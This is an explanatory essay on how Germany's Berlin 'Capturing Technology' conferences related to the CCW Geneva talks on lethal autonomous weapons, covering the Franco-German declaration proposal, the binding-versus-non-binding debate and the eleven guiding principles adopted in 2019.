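# How Germany's "Capturing Technology" conferences fed into the CCW autonomous weapons talks

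## The Berlin conferences and the Geneva talks

"Capturing Technology. Rethinking Arms Control" is a series of conferences on new military technology that the German Federal Foreign Office started in Berlin in March 2019. The ministry held a second conference in 2020 and a third in 2024. The 2019 conference covered four subjects, including lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), the diplomatic term for weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. States had been discussing these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

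The Berlin conferences had no power to make rules. A national ministry ran them, and researchers, company representatives and campaigners attended alongside diplomats. Only the CCW states could adopt anything on behalf of the CCW, so any influence the conferences had on the rules would appear in the Geneva talks.

### How the Geneva talks work

The CCW dates from 1980 and entered into force in December 1983. It is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, and it deals with weapons that cause combatants needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. As UN Geneva explained in *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2019), the convention itself contains only general provisions. All the prohibitions and restrictions are in annexed protocols, a structure the drafters chose for its flexibility. A rule on autonomous weapons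 could therefore take the form of a new protocol. The convention had 125 parties in March 2019. By November 2026 it had 128, according to the Lausanne law professor Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

The parties decide by consensus, so one government can stop a proposal however many others are in favour. At the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, Russia blocked the agenda on the opening Monday and on the last day refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The other states had to settle for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which left the instrument's content and legal status open.

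Governments that find the consensus rule intolerable can negotiate outside the CCW. Human Rights Watch (2019) pointed out that the treaties banning antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions were both negotiated that way, after the CCW had failed to deal with those weapons. But consensus is also useful to supporters of regulation, because an adopted text has no declared opponent among the parties, which include Russia and the United States.

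The UN Human Rights Council discussed "lethal autonomous robots" in May 2013, and that November the CCW parties agreed by consensus to hold their own talks on autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty ban, called this consensus a rare feat in disarmament diplomacy. Three informal meetings of experts followed, each lasting about a week. A French ambassador chaired the first, in May 2014. Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany chaired the next two, in April 2015 and April 2016, according to the timeline published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Germany therefore had a leading role in the Geneva talks well before its Berlin conference series began.

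The informal meetings had little official authority. Under the 2016 meeting's mandate, as reproduced by UNODA, the chair reported "in his personal capacity" and participants could make recommendations only by consensus. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference made the talks more formal by establishing an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) on the next annual meeting restates this decision. Every CCW party is a member of the GGE, and UNODA notes that other states, international organisations, academics and civil society may also attend.

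Campaigners had some reason to welcome the change. Earlier GGEs under the CCW had led to negotiations on new binding protocols, as the British organisation Article 36 observed in *States to start formal talks on killer robots in 2017* (2016). This one made slower progress. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that binds the states that join it. At the annual CCW meeting in November 2018, Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United States indicated that they would not support such negotiations. The parties agreed only to seven more days of talks in 2019, on 25–29 March and 20–21 August, chaired by Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia. The programme included the challenge that such weapons pose to IHL, the human element in the use of lethal force, and possible policy options.

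### The conference of 15 March 2019

The first Berlin conference took place ten days before that session opened. Around 450 experts, politicians and diplomats attended, according to DW (2019), Germany's international broadcaster. The programme was much wider than the GGE's, covering autonomous weapons, cyber weapons, biotechnology and new missiles. The organisers' stated aim, reproduced by the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, was to ask whether existing arms control arrangements needed adjusting to such technologies.

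Foreign Minister Heiko Maas opened the day. In *Speech by Federal Foreign Minister Heiko Maas at the conference* (2019), he argued that arms control rules had nearly always come too late. His example was poison gas, which states prohibited in 1925, after it had killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War. He then made four proposals.

Maas addressed autonomous weapons first. He called weapons beyond human control an attack on human dignity. He also said that fully autonomous weapons are open to manipulation and miscalculation, and that they make arms races and automatic escalation, which he called "flash wars", virtually inevitable. He wanted progress in Geneva that same year, by which he meant that states should establish internationally "the principle of effective human control over all lethal weapons systems". He said this would be a major step towards a global prohibition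 of fully autonomous weapons.

So the aim for 2019 was an agreed principle, with prohibition as a later goal. Maas did not name the principle's legal form. Short press accounts often missed the distinction between the two goals. Partan (2019), in *Germany Seeks Control for New Weapons*, summarised the proposal as a call for rules to ban fully autonomous weapons and to require human control, which treats the two as equal aims. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which had campaigners in the room, noted by contrast in its *Report on Activities* (2020) that Maas had said new rules were needed but had not explicitly proposed negotiating a ban treaty.

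His other three proposals concerned different forums. He called for an international dialogue on missile technology and suggested that the experts present could form its core. He wanted universal norms of behaviour in cyberspace, starting from interests that all states share, such as safe aviation and working banks. He thought the UN and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe already had the necessary processes. On biotechnology, he promised that Germany would work towards a permanent body of scientific experts under the Biological Weapons Convention.

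The conference played a different role on missiles. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, told the conference that no UN process existed for hypersonic weapons or for missiles more broadly. The conference could fill that gap, and it led to the Missile Dialogue Initiative. Autonomous weapons already had the GGE, with its own chair, dates and programme, so the conference could add political support to those talks but had no similar gap to fill.

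Maas also used the occasion to issue a joint text, which he called a "Political Declaration", with two fellow ministers, Margot Wallström of Sweden and Stef Blok of the Netherlands. It covered arms control as a whole and is separate from the similarly named political declaration on autonomous weapons that France and Germany were then proposing to the GGE. *Germany Backs UN Chief in Countering Autonomous Weapons* (Jaura, 2019) quotes it at the greatest length. The ministers pledged to strengthen existing biological, chemical, conventional and nuclear agreements, and called on Russia to return to compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty before August. They also asked for closer analysis of new technologies, more dialogue with scientists and industry about ethical standards, and work to "identify the need for further regulation and new arms control arrangements".

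Despite its title, Jaura's article quotes nothing about autonomous weapons, the CCW or the GGE from the declaration. The closest passage is a general statement that states must develop and use all weapons in full compliance with existing international law. The Associated Press report carried by Fox News led with the appeal to Russia. If the 2019 conference gave the GGE anything specific, it is more likely to be in Maas's speech than in the declaration.

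Several people with a direct interest in the Geneva talks were in Berlin that day. In her remarks, published as *Countering Challenges Affecting Disarmament, Arms Control and Non-Proliferation* (2019), Nakamitsu said the conference was meeting on the eve of the next GGE session, and she offered her office's help to states that wanted to build on the common ground of 2018. She also repeated Secretary-General António Guterres's position that weapons with the discretion to take human lives should be banned. Her own list of possible responses was broader, ranging from industry self-regulation through political measures to legally binding instruments "if required".

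Kathleen Lawand, who led the Red Cross's work on arms, told Reuters that the weakness of multilateral organisations made regulation difficult just when it was urgent. Cyprus Mail published her comment in *World must keep lethal weapons under human control, Germany says* (2019). Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch attended as coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and pressed Germany to seek a treaty instead of a non-binding declaration. In a paper published by the Protestant aid agency Brot für die Welt, German organisations had already urged the government to use the conference to set a new direction for its policy on autonomous weapons.

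The campaign brought nearly 100 of its members to Berlin for a strategy meeting on 22 and 23 March, then joined the GGE in Geneva on 25 March. Guterres again called for a prohibition under international law in his message to the opening session (*Secretary-General's message to Meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts*, United Nations, 2019). Delegates therefore heard the UN's position directly from the UN, regardless of what Nakamitsu had said in Berlin.

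### The conferences of 2020 and 2024

The second conference, on 5 and 6 November 2020, took place largely online because of the pandemic. Maas spoke from home, in quarantine after contact with an infected person. He put the attendance at 1,000 experts. *International Conference of the German Federal Foreign Office*, by Graef and Kütt, who ran one of the conference's four preparatory workshops, reports more than 1,000 participants.

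The CCW states adopted eleven guiding principles on LAWS in November 2019. Maas cited them in *Speech by Federal Foreign Minister Heiko Maas at the conference* (2020), where he told the audience that they were already part of an effort to create new norms. He gave four examples: the growth of the conference itself, the Missile Dialogue Initiative, the guiding principles and a set of European Union cyber sanctions. Of the principles, he said only that "we have contributed to an agreement" on a first set, meant to ensure human accountability for the use of autonomous weapons. He listed the conference and the principles together but did not say that one had led to the other.

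Unlike in 2019, he also did not set the GGE a new goal. He addressed his main proposal this time to the European Union. He and colleagues from the Czech Republic, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden suggested a strategic process on the responsible military use of new technologies.

The closest contact with Geneva came in a side session on the military use of artificial intelligence, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute hosted for over 200 participants (SIPRI 2020). They considered familiar arms control tools and newer approaches to the humanitarian and strategic risks. The chair of the GGE spoke there, along with experts from the Red Cross, NATO, UNODA, Airbus and two organisations active in the debate on autonomous weapons, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and the Future of Life Institute. The chair may have brought ideas from the session back to the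 GGE, but there is no 2020 GGE report to check this against because of the pandemic.

The third conference, held on 28 June 2024, almost four years after the second, shifted the subject to artificial intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Rethinking Arms Control* (2024) explains that the ministry chose this subject because it was already working on autonomous weapons in depth, whereas debate about AI and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons was still at an early stage. The ministry counted 190 experts, while Germany (2024), in a statement to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, gave a figure of "up to 160" participants. Either figure is less than half the attendance at the first conference. The ministry appears to have held no further conference in the series as of December 2026.

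### What "fed into" could mean

The statement to the OPCW is an example of a documented link between a Berlin conference and a treaty body. In it, German diplomats named the conference, told the OPCW's Executive Council what the panel on chemical weapons had discussed, and described the conference as a first step in Germany's contribution to the debate. For autonomous weapons, the claim that the Berlin conferences "fed into" the Geneva talks could mean at least four things, each of which needs different evidence.

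The most concrete link between a Berlin conference and the Geneva talks would be a paper. States and other participants submit working papers to the GGE, and UNODA lists them by year, so a summary of a conference would leave a record. In April 2020, the German Federal Foreign Office held the Berlin Forum, an online meeting on LAWS, as part of a diplomatic initiative called the Alliance for Multilateralism. A paper from the forum did go to Geneva, but the forum was not part of the "Capturing Technology" series.

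Wording from the Berlin conferences could also have entered GGE texts. Showing this would require a phrase that speakers used in Berlin, that later appeared in a GGE text, and that was not already in use in Geneva. This test is hard to meet because the GGE had agreed ten of its eleven guiding principles in 2018, before the first Berlin conference.

A third possibility is that a government makes a political commitment in Berlin and its diplomats repeat it in Geneva. Maas's call for a principle of human control is the obvious candidate. Repetition alone would show that Germany was consistent, but not that the conference produced the position. Maas had already called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly in September 2018.

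Finally, the same people may have taken part in both, which is the easiest link to establish. Wareham went from one to the other in March 2019, and the GGE's chair spoke at the 2020 conference. The overlap was closer still inside the German ministry, where the researcher Jana Baldus worked as an intern on both Germany's preparations for talks on autonomous weapons and a conference in the series, according to a profile by the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF). But shared attendance is weak evidence of shared content. Regina Surber of ICT4Peace was at the Berlin conference in March 2019, where her organisation mainly followed the discussions on biotechnology. Less than two weeks later she was in Geneva for the GGE session, on a panel that ICT4Peace described as being about artificial intelligence. A German military adviser gave the panel's opening remarks.

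## Why France and Germany proposed a political declaration instead of a treaty

In November 2017, sixteen months before the first Berlin conference, France and Germany submitted a working paper recommending that the CCW states adopt a political declaration on LAWS. States that endorse such a declaration make a political commitment that isn't legally binding, so a government that ignores it may lose credibility but breaks no law.

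Unlike a political declaration, a treaty or a new CCW protocol would legally bind the states that joined it. A code of conduct would be more detailed than a declaration but equally non-binding in law. *Crunch Time* (Kayser and Beck, 2018), a survey of European positions for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, reports that Germany described such a code as a "politically binding set of rules" for developing and using LAWS. Some governments wanted no new text, arguing that states only had to apply existing law better, for instance through the legal reviews of new weapons required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

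Even if a declaration mostly repeated existing law, it could state the requirement for human control explicitly. According to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), delegates noted that international humanitarian law does not expressly mention human control, although one can derive the idea from the duty to comply with that law.

### The working paper of November 2017

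France and Germany's paper proposed a declaration, a later code of conduct and a committee of technical experts. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists it as "For consideration by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)" (CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.4).

The declaration would affirm that humans should make the final decisions on the use of force and should keep control over autonomous weapons systems. It would not prejudge policy outcomes, so a government could endorse it and still argue for or against a treaty.

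France and Germany set out the content of the proposed declaration in joint statements to the GGE in 2018. As Kayser and Beck quote them, participating states would commit to the full application of international law, human accountability for the use of lethal weapons, responsibility for their design, and "sufficient human control". They would also take practical national measures to carry out these commitments. Control would count as sufficient if people had enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and understood how the two interact. This standard depends on what operators know and does not require a person to approve each target or to be able to stop an attack.

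The code of conduct would follow the declaration, along with measures to build confidence between states. Germany suggested, for example, sharing information about new weapons and giving other states access to certain facilities. It also proposed developing best practices for export controls, particularly on software.

The committee of experts would work within the CCW and monitor the technology, so that diplomats would learn of important developments early. Latvia and Poland liked the idea and suggested that the experts report to the GGE. Cuba and Brazil worried that the committee's membership, unlike the GGE's, would be limited. France and Germany repeated the proposal in an outline in the United Nations (2021) document series, where they credited it to their 2017 paper.

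The two governments thought states could agree on principles without first agreeing on an exact definition of LAWS. But they said the talks concerned only fully autonomous weapons, which in their view did not yet exist. France's own definition was especially narrow, covering systems that had no human supervision after activation, had no link to a chain of command, and could set themselves new rules without human approval. France added that such systems had no military use.

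A rule against weapons of that kind would have restricted France very little. The French definition was also open to dispute. A 2018 working paper from the Bundesakademie für Sicherheitspolitik, the German government's security policy academy, discussed a definition based on whether a weapon selects and attacks targets without human control, which some existing weapons may already meet. However, the proposed commitment to human control was broader than the French definition because it referred to lethal weapons systems in general.

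### Support and opposition, 2017–2018

Governments began to take sides within days. On 16 November 2017, Belgium, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Switzerland supported work on a declaration, according to *In pursuit of the unizonk* (Acheson, 2017), a daily report on the talks. Argentina, Brazil and Chile wanted a treaty but would accept a declaration as an interim step. Chile asked that it include a commitment to a moratorium. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 100 mostly developing countries, said that no voluntary measure could substitute for binding law.

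Several military powers objected for the opposite reason. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported that Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States strongly opposed even discussing politically binding measures. China also rejected a declaration and a code of conduct. In *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems*, Teicher (2017) thought that a critical mass of states was ready to issue a declaration. He concluded that the consensus rule had stopped them, because the United States and Russia, among others, considered it too early to negotiate one.

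According to *One coin, two sides* (Pytlak, 2018), Belgium, Bulgaria and Luxembourg backed the Franco-German proposal at the April 2018 session. Italy was interested but open to other ideas, and Spain wanted a code of conduct alongside the declaration. Switzerland suggested a more demanding text, with a working definition of autonomous weapons and a shared understanding of what autonomy means in finding and attacking a target. The United States still wanted neither a politically nor a legally binding document.

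Supporters wanted the declaration for different reasons. Belgium called the Franco-German options the most realistic way forward and did not rule out legal measures once the debate had matured. Bulgaria described a declaration as an "important interim step towards more tangible outcomes". Finland wanted agreed principles to remind states of their existing IHL commitments, and thought different standards for existing and new weapons would be a problem.

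Support for a ban was growing too. The number of states in favour rose from 22 in November 2017 to 26 after the April session, with Austria and China among the additions. In August, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty that would guarantee "meaningful human control" over a weapon's critical functions of selecting and attacking targets. This positive duty to keep humans in control would in effect rule out weapons that made such control impossible.

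Germany proposed a different mandate for 2019, under which the GGE would continue "with a focus on exploring and agreeing options for an Outcome Document". The proposal avoided the word "negotiate" and did not specify the document's legal status, so it could have led to a declaration but did not commit anyone to one.

Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States thought it too early for any concrete measure, according to Kayser and Beck. Decisions required consensus, so neither new mandate was adopted. The GGE recommended only more talks on the existing terms. But it also affirmed ten "possible guiding principles", so the states that refused a declaration still accepted some common language.

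### Germany's promise of a global ban

While German diplomats were promoting a declaration, their government's 2018 coalition agreement contained a promise that sounded much stronger. In it, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats rejected autonomous weapons beyond human control and promised to work against them worldwide. Rubner (2020), in *Diplomats vs. Robots*, translates the pledge as a wish to "condemn" these weapons, while *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, says they are to be "proscribed around the world". The German verb, *ächten*, can mean either. A declaration could fulfil a promise to condemn the weapons, but a promise to outlaw them would seem to need a treaty.

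Campaigners understood the pledge as support for a ban, as did Euronews (2019), which reported that the 2013 and 2018 coalition agreements had both endorsed one. Foreign Minister Maas encouraged this reading in September 2018, when he asked the UN General Assembly to support "our initiative to ban fully autonomous weapons". German officials then said that the government was not pursuing a ban for the time being and wanted a political declaration, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban* (2018).

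Maas spoke in similar terms to the Bundestag, the German parliament, that year. In the speech, published by the German Federal Foreign Office, he said weapons that kill without any human control "need to be prohibited worldwide" and called this the goal of a German initiative at the UN. He then turned to hypersonic and space weapons and announced the first Berlin conference, to be held the following year, on how to regulate "such weapons". He thus linked the conference to other technologies and assigned autonomous weapons to the UN.

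Maas's words and his officials' explanation are compatible if the declaration was a first step and the ban a later goal, which is the order Maas described in Berlin in March 2019. But it is doubtful that France shared the goal of a ban. French diplomats told the GGE that a treaty would be premature, and also that it was neither realistic nor desirable. France might have supported a treaty later if its only objection had been timing, but it had no reason to work towards one it considered undesirable.

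The ECFR commentary calls Germany's stance "a position aimed at pleasing everyone" and traces it to three conflicting interests. German public unease about military technology favoured a ban. The government, however, wanted Germany to become a leader in artificial intelligence and may have worried about limiting its options too early. It also wanted a joint position with France, which would not support a full ban.

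France had military plans that a broadly worded treaty might have affected. In an April 2018 letter, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) thanked France for bringing autonomous weapons to the CCW, but also raised a new French programme with Dassault Aviation and Thales to develop artificial intelligence for combat aircraft. One of the programme's stated aims was to improve "decision-making autonomy". French diplomats said that military AI was meant to assist human commanders, not replace them, and the programme does not prove why France opposed a treaty.

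The German government also took a narrow view of which weapons its pledge covered. In a 2018 reply to a parliamentary question, published by the Bundestag, it said that its answers concerned only conceivable future weapons that would exclude humans entirely from decisions over life and death. In February 2019 the parliamentary group of Maas's party, the Social Democrats, called for further work towards a ban on weapons beyond human control (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, 2019).

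### The argument over binding and non-binding rules

The case for a declaration depends on four claims: the CCW can act only by consensus, the main military powers reject a treaty, a treaty without them would bind few of the states likely to build autonomous weapons, and a non-binding norm can become binding later. If all four are true, a declaration is the best available way to start.

The consensus rule applied to a declaration as well as to a treaty. The United States and Russia had rejected both, so in 2017 and 2018 the softer proposal did not overcome the obstacle it was designed to avoid. Defenders of the Franco-German approach can point to the ten principles that both governments allowed the GGE to affirm in August 2018. These show that non-binding language could win consensus in some form, though they contain no commitment to "sufficient human control".

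Opponents of the German approach also questioned whether states had to stay in the CCW. The Greens and the Left, then in opposition, wanted willing states to agree a ban elsewhere if necessary. The Bundestag rejected three of their proposals in 2020. France continued to defend the CCW, arguing in its *Working Paper* (2024) that finishing the process there offered the best chance of an effective international framework. Human Rights Watch (2024) urged France to work for a new treaty alongside the hundred or so countries that wanted to strengthen IHL.

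The claim that the military powers rejected a treaty was broadly right about the United States and Russia but less clearly right about China. Euronews listed China among the states whose opposition to a ban had led Maas to prefer a declaration. Yet Kayser and Beck counted China among the states calling for a ban from April 2018, five months after it had refused to support a declaration. China may have supported a ban only on narrowly defined weapons. Even so, a less binding text was not necessarily more acceptable to every major power.

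Rubner doubts that a treaty without these powers would achieve much. He notes that the states willing to join a ban neither intended to develop autonomous weapons nor were able to. His main example is the Convention on Cluster Munitions, a ban negotiated outside the CCW. By late 2020 it had 110 parties, but the main producers and users of cluster munitions had not joined.

Supporters of a treaty reply that a binding ban influences the states outside it and eventually leads them to join. The cluster munitions figures so far count against the claim that outsiders eventually join, but they do not show whether the ban has changed how outsiders behave. Rubner's objection also applies to declarations. If the United States and Russia refused to endorse one, it too would consist of promises by states that were not the main concern. His argument favours a declaration only if the military powers would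 endorse a softer text.

Rubner gives several arguments for a non-binding declaration. States hesitate to limit their armed forces before they know what a technology can do, and they accept non-binding rules more readily because they can depart from them if circumstances change. A declaration could set basic rules early and later serve as the basis for a treaty. Its content might also become part of customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross consulted many non-binding sources for its study of customary international humanitarian law. Rubner adds that states have broken arms control treaties and that non-binding rules have had good effects, so he sees no clear link between whether a rule is legally binding and whether states comply with it. A report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe also supported moving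 in stages, with a code of conduct to guide the negotiators of an eventual convention.

A declaration's flexibility makes it easier for governments to accept, but also easier to abandon. If autonomous weapons gave armies a real advantage, governments would have the strongest reason to break their promises when those promises mattered most. Acheson (2017) reported in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* that the Nobel Women's Initiative, a campaign group, told the GGE that a code of conduct could legitimise research towards fully autonomous weapons. Algeria wanted a treaty first and voluntary measures afterwards.

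Frank Sauer, a German expert on autonomous weapons, accepted that a declaration was a good first step, but he told the ECFR commentary's author he was concerned that some countries would support it in order to make it the last one. The proposal offered little protection against this, because the measures that would follow the declaration were a code of conduct, confidence-building measures and expert monitoring, none of which committed states to negotiate a treaty. Argentina had suggested a remedy in 2017, when it said it could support a declaration intended as the starting point for a legally binding instrument. France had little reason to accept that condition, because it considered such an instrument undesirable.

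Campaigners were open to political declarations on other issues. On 22 November 2017, five days after the GGE session ended, Article 36 (2017) called for one on the use of explosive weapons in populated areas. It wanted that declaration to improve national policies on how armed forces use existing weapons. But campaigners wanted states to give up autonomous weapons before anyone deployed them, and they did not trust a voluntary promise to achieve that.

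## The eleven guiding principles and where they came from

The guiding principles are eleven short statements about law, human responsibility and policy on autonomous weapons. The GGE affirmed ten of them at its session of 27–31 August 2018, more than six months before the first Berlin conference, and called them "possible guiding principles". In a summary included in the United Nations report on that session, the chair, Amandeep Singh Gill of India, wrote that delegations described the ten as an "early harvest" that they could update as work progressed. In August 2019 the GGE added a principle on human-machine interaction and recommended dropping the word "possible".

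The new principle became (c), so eight of the older ones moved down a letter. A 2018 document that cites principle (c) therefore means the present (d). The wording of the original ten stayed the same. In plain words, the principles are:

| Subject | Principle | Content | First affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable law | (a) | IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, including any future LAWS. | August 2018 |
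| | (h) | States should consider how the new technologies could help to uphold IHL and other legal obligations. | August 2018, as (g) |
| Human responsibility and control | (b) | Humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. States should consider this across a weapon's whole life cycle. | August 2018 |
| | (c) | Human-machine interaction should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law. It may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life. Its quality and extent should depend on factors such as the operational context and the capabilities of the whole system. | August 2019 |
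| | (d) | States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, including by operating them within a responsible chain of human command and control. | August 2018, as (c) |
| Weapon reviews and safeguards | (e) | States that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. | August 2018, as (d) |
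| | (f) | States should consider physical security, protection against hacking and false data, and the risk that the weapons will spread or reach terrorist groups. | August 2018, as (e) |
| | (g) | Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of designing, developing, testing and deploying new technology in any weapon. | August 2018, as (f) |
| Limits on regulation | (i) | Policy measures should not treat the technologies as if they were human. | August 2018, as (h) |
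| | (j) | CCW discussions and measures should not hamper progress in, or access to, peaceful uses of autonomous technology. | August 2018, as (i) |
| | (k) | The CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue and seeks to balance military necessity and humanitarian considerations. | August 2018, as (j) |

### How the GGE negotiated principle (c)

Only principle (c) could have come from the Berlin conference of March 2019, but it uses almost the same words as the GGE's 2018 report, which had already recommended more discussion of "the extent and quality of the human-machine interaction" over a weapon's life cycle. Human-machine interaction was also on the GGE's 2018 agenda, and France and the United States each submitted a paper with that phrase in its title in August 2018.

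Most states preferred the term "human control". According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's SIPRI chapter, *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Australia and the United States objected that people understood "control" in different and even contradictory ways. The United States proposed "human judgement" instead. Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom offered compromises, including "human supervision" and "human involvement".

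The 2019 chair, Gjorgjinski, had only seven days of official meetings, so he added three days of informal ones. His first draft conclusions, in May, arranged the points under negotiation beneath the ten existing principles. In June he presented some points as possible new principles, according to his *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (United Nations, 2019). At the informal meeting of 28 June, which more than 50 states attended, Wareham (2019) told the chair that her coalition of campaigners objected to "more guiding principles" and other measures short of new law.

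The chair issued further drafts on 9, 19 and 21 August, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. In *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), the EU asked on 20 August for additional principles, "particularly on human-machine interaction", and said that states needed a common understanding of how much human control the law required.

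The final meeting ran until 03:08 on 22 August. Acheson (2019) reported in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* that France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed putting "human control" into the new principle. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and South Africa tried and failed to restore the term to the report. Acheson writes for a group that campaigns for a ban. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin attribute the term's removal from the report to American insistence alone, so the evidence about the United States is stronger than that about France.

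None of these accounts names a state as the author of (c) or mentions the Berlin conference. The chair probably wrote the first version, since he drafted the texts that delegations negotiated, and the EU publicly supported the idea. Maas had asked in Berlin that same year for a principle of "effective human control", and (c) is the closest the GGE came to one. Yet its subject and much of its wording were already in Geneva documents in 2018, and the GGE left out "control", the word he most wanted. Germany and several other states had to settle for an American offer to discuss human control in future.

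### Adoption in November 2019

The CCW states adopted all eleven principles on 15 November 2019, the last day of their annual meeting. The principles appear in the third annex to the meeting's final report (United Nations, 2019). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) welcomed the addition of principle (c).

States found it harder to agree on what the GGE should do next. Its new task was to consider, clarify and develop "aspects of the normative and operational framework" on these weapons, in time for the 2021 Review Conference. Nobody defined the framework. According to Acheson (2019), in *This cannot be kicked down the road any further*, the chair chose the phrase because it was ambiguous, so supporters of a treaty could read it as a treaty and others as political guidelines or something weaker. Russia objected to the word "development", but the November meeting kept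 it. Almost all states wanted 30 days of talks over the two years, while Russia wanted 20. They agreed on 10 days in 2020 and between 10 and 20 in 2021.

### The Foreign Office's claim about a Franco-German draft

*Foreign Minister Maas on agreement of guiding principles* (2019), which the German Federal Foreign Office published on the day of the adoption, says that Germany had achieved many of its key demands. It explains that the principles contain "a large number of the proposals" from a draft political declaration that France and Germany had introduced into the negotiations in 2018.

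The GGE's lists of documents for 2018 include no such draft, although the two governments may have circulated one informally. The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) does describe their proposed declaration as it stood in April, the GGE's report describes it again in August, and Kayser and Beck quoted the two governments' joint statements that year. These records support part of the ministry's claim.

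The principles match the French and German proposals most closely on law and accountability. France and Germany had sought a commitment to international law, and principle (a) affirms one for IHL. Principles (b) and (d) apply from development to use, so they cover the French and German points on accountability and design. The legal reviews, security precautions and risk assessments in (e), (f) and (g) are practical national measures of the kind the two countries had proposed.

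The principles are weaker on human decisions than the declaration France and Germany had proposed. Under that declaration, humans would make the final decisions on the use of force. Principle (b) makes humans responsible for such decisions, so a weapon could still choose its own target as long as someone answers for the result. The principles leave out the proposal's "sufficient human control". Principle (d) mentions control only as part of the chain of command, and (c) uses "interaction" instead, which could describe almost any contact between a person and a weapon. The principles also omit the transparency measures and the technology review that France and Germany had proposed.

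Principles (h), (i), (j) and (k) have no counterpart in the recorded outline of the declaration. Richard Moyes's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (Article 36, 2019) names the United States as the main force behind (h).

The ministry's claim therefore fairly describes the overlap, but the overlapping points were the least controversial ones. Moyes observes that no state in the talks had denied that IHL applied to these weapons. The Non-Aligned Movement also proposed principles, in papers entitled "General Principles" that it submitted in 2017 and 2018. A shared point about law or accountability could have come from many delegations. Human control would have been better evidence of Franco-German influence, because the two governments had made it central to their proposal, but the GGE did not adopt it and, if Acheson is right, France helped to keep it out.

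The claim is also weak evidence of the Berlin conference's influence. Any proposals that France and Germany made in the 2018 talks reached Geneva through their diplomats, before the conference series began.

### Red lines or guidance for further talks

In the ministry's statement, Maas also said that states had reached consensus on "red lines", and the background note called the principles "the first politically binding regulations". Moyes reads them as guidance for further work. He points to the introductory paragraph, which refers to "the continued work of the Group" and affirms the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Principles (i) and (j) also refer to "potential" policy measures, which implies that the principles are not themselves such measures.

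The ministry's view has some merit. The EU told the GGE in August 2019 that the principles were meant to guide how states act, and encouraged governments to apply them in national policy. Adoption by consensus also gave them political weight, since critics could hold any CCW state to a text it had accepted.

But the text contains very few commitments that a state could break. "Must" appears only in (b), (d) and (e), and (d) and (e) refer to obligations that states already have under international law. The other principles either set out what states "should" do or describe an existing situation. A red line would have to identify a weapon or a use that states give up, and none of the eleven does. Kayser and Beck (2019) found in *Convergence?* that all European states agreed there was a red line beyond which more autonomy became unacceptable. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin likewise saw a consensus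 among the CCW states that autonomy in weapons cannot be unlimited. Maas's phrase fits that shared view better than it fits the principles, which do not specify where the limit lies.

In March 2019, France and Germany suggested using the ten principles as a basis for their political declaration, so they did not see the principles as the declaration itself. Bulgaria also wanted to include them in a political declaration. Human Rights Watch (2020) later told the GGE that the principles "were never intended to be an end in themselves". In 2021 the GGE was still considering them as a text that states might develop further, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

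Article 36 campaigns for new rules and so has a reason to play down the principles, but many of Moyes's criticisms concern wording that anyone can check. He thinks (e) adds nothing of value because it repeats an existing treaty obligation. Principle (f) could apply to any weapon, and in his view its reference to terrorist groups sets a bad precedent, since any party to a conflict can commit crimes of terror. He considers the fear behind (j) exaggerated because the ban on blinding laser weapons had no visible effect on civilian technology. He also notes that (k) does not describe the CCW as the appropriate forum, and he treats whether the CCW's working methods could produce a meaningful outcome as a separate question.

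He is less critical of two other principles. Principle (i) is a useful reminder, because people who say a machine cannot apply the proportionality rule forget that the rule binds humans. Principle (g) could prove the most productive. It covers every weapon and does not depend on a treaty, so states could use it to justify assessing harms that IHL ignores, such as the cumulative effect of many attacks.

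### What the principles mean for one weapon

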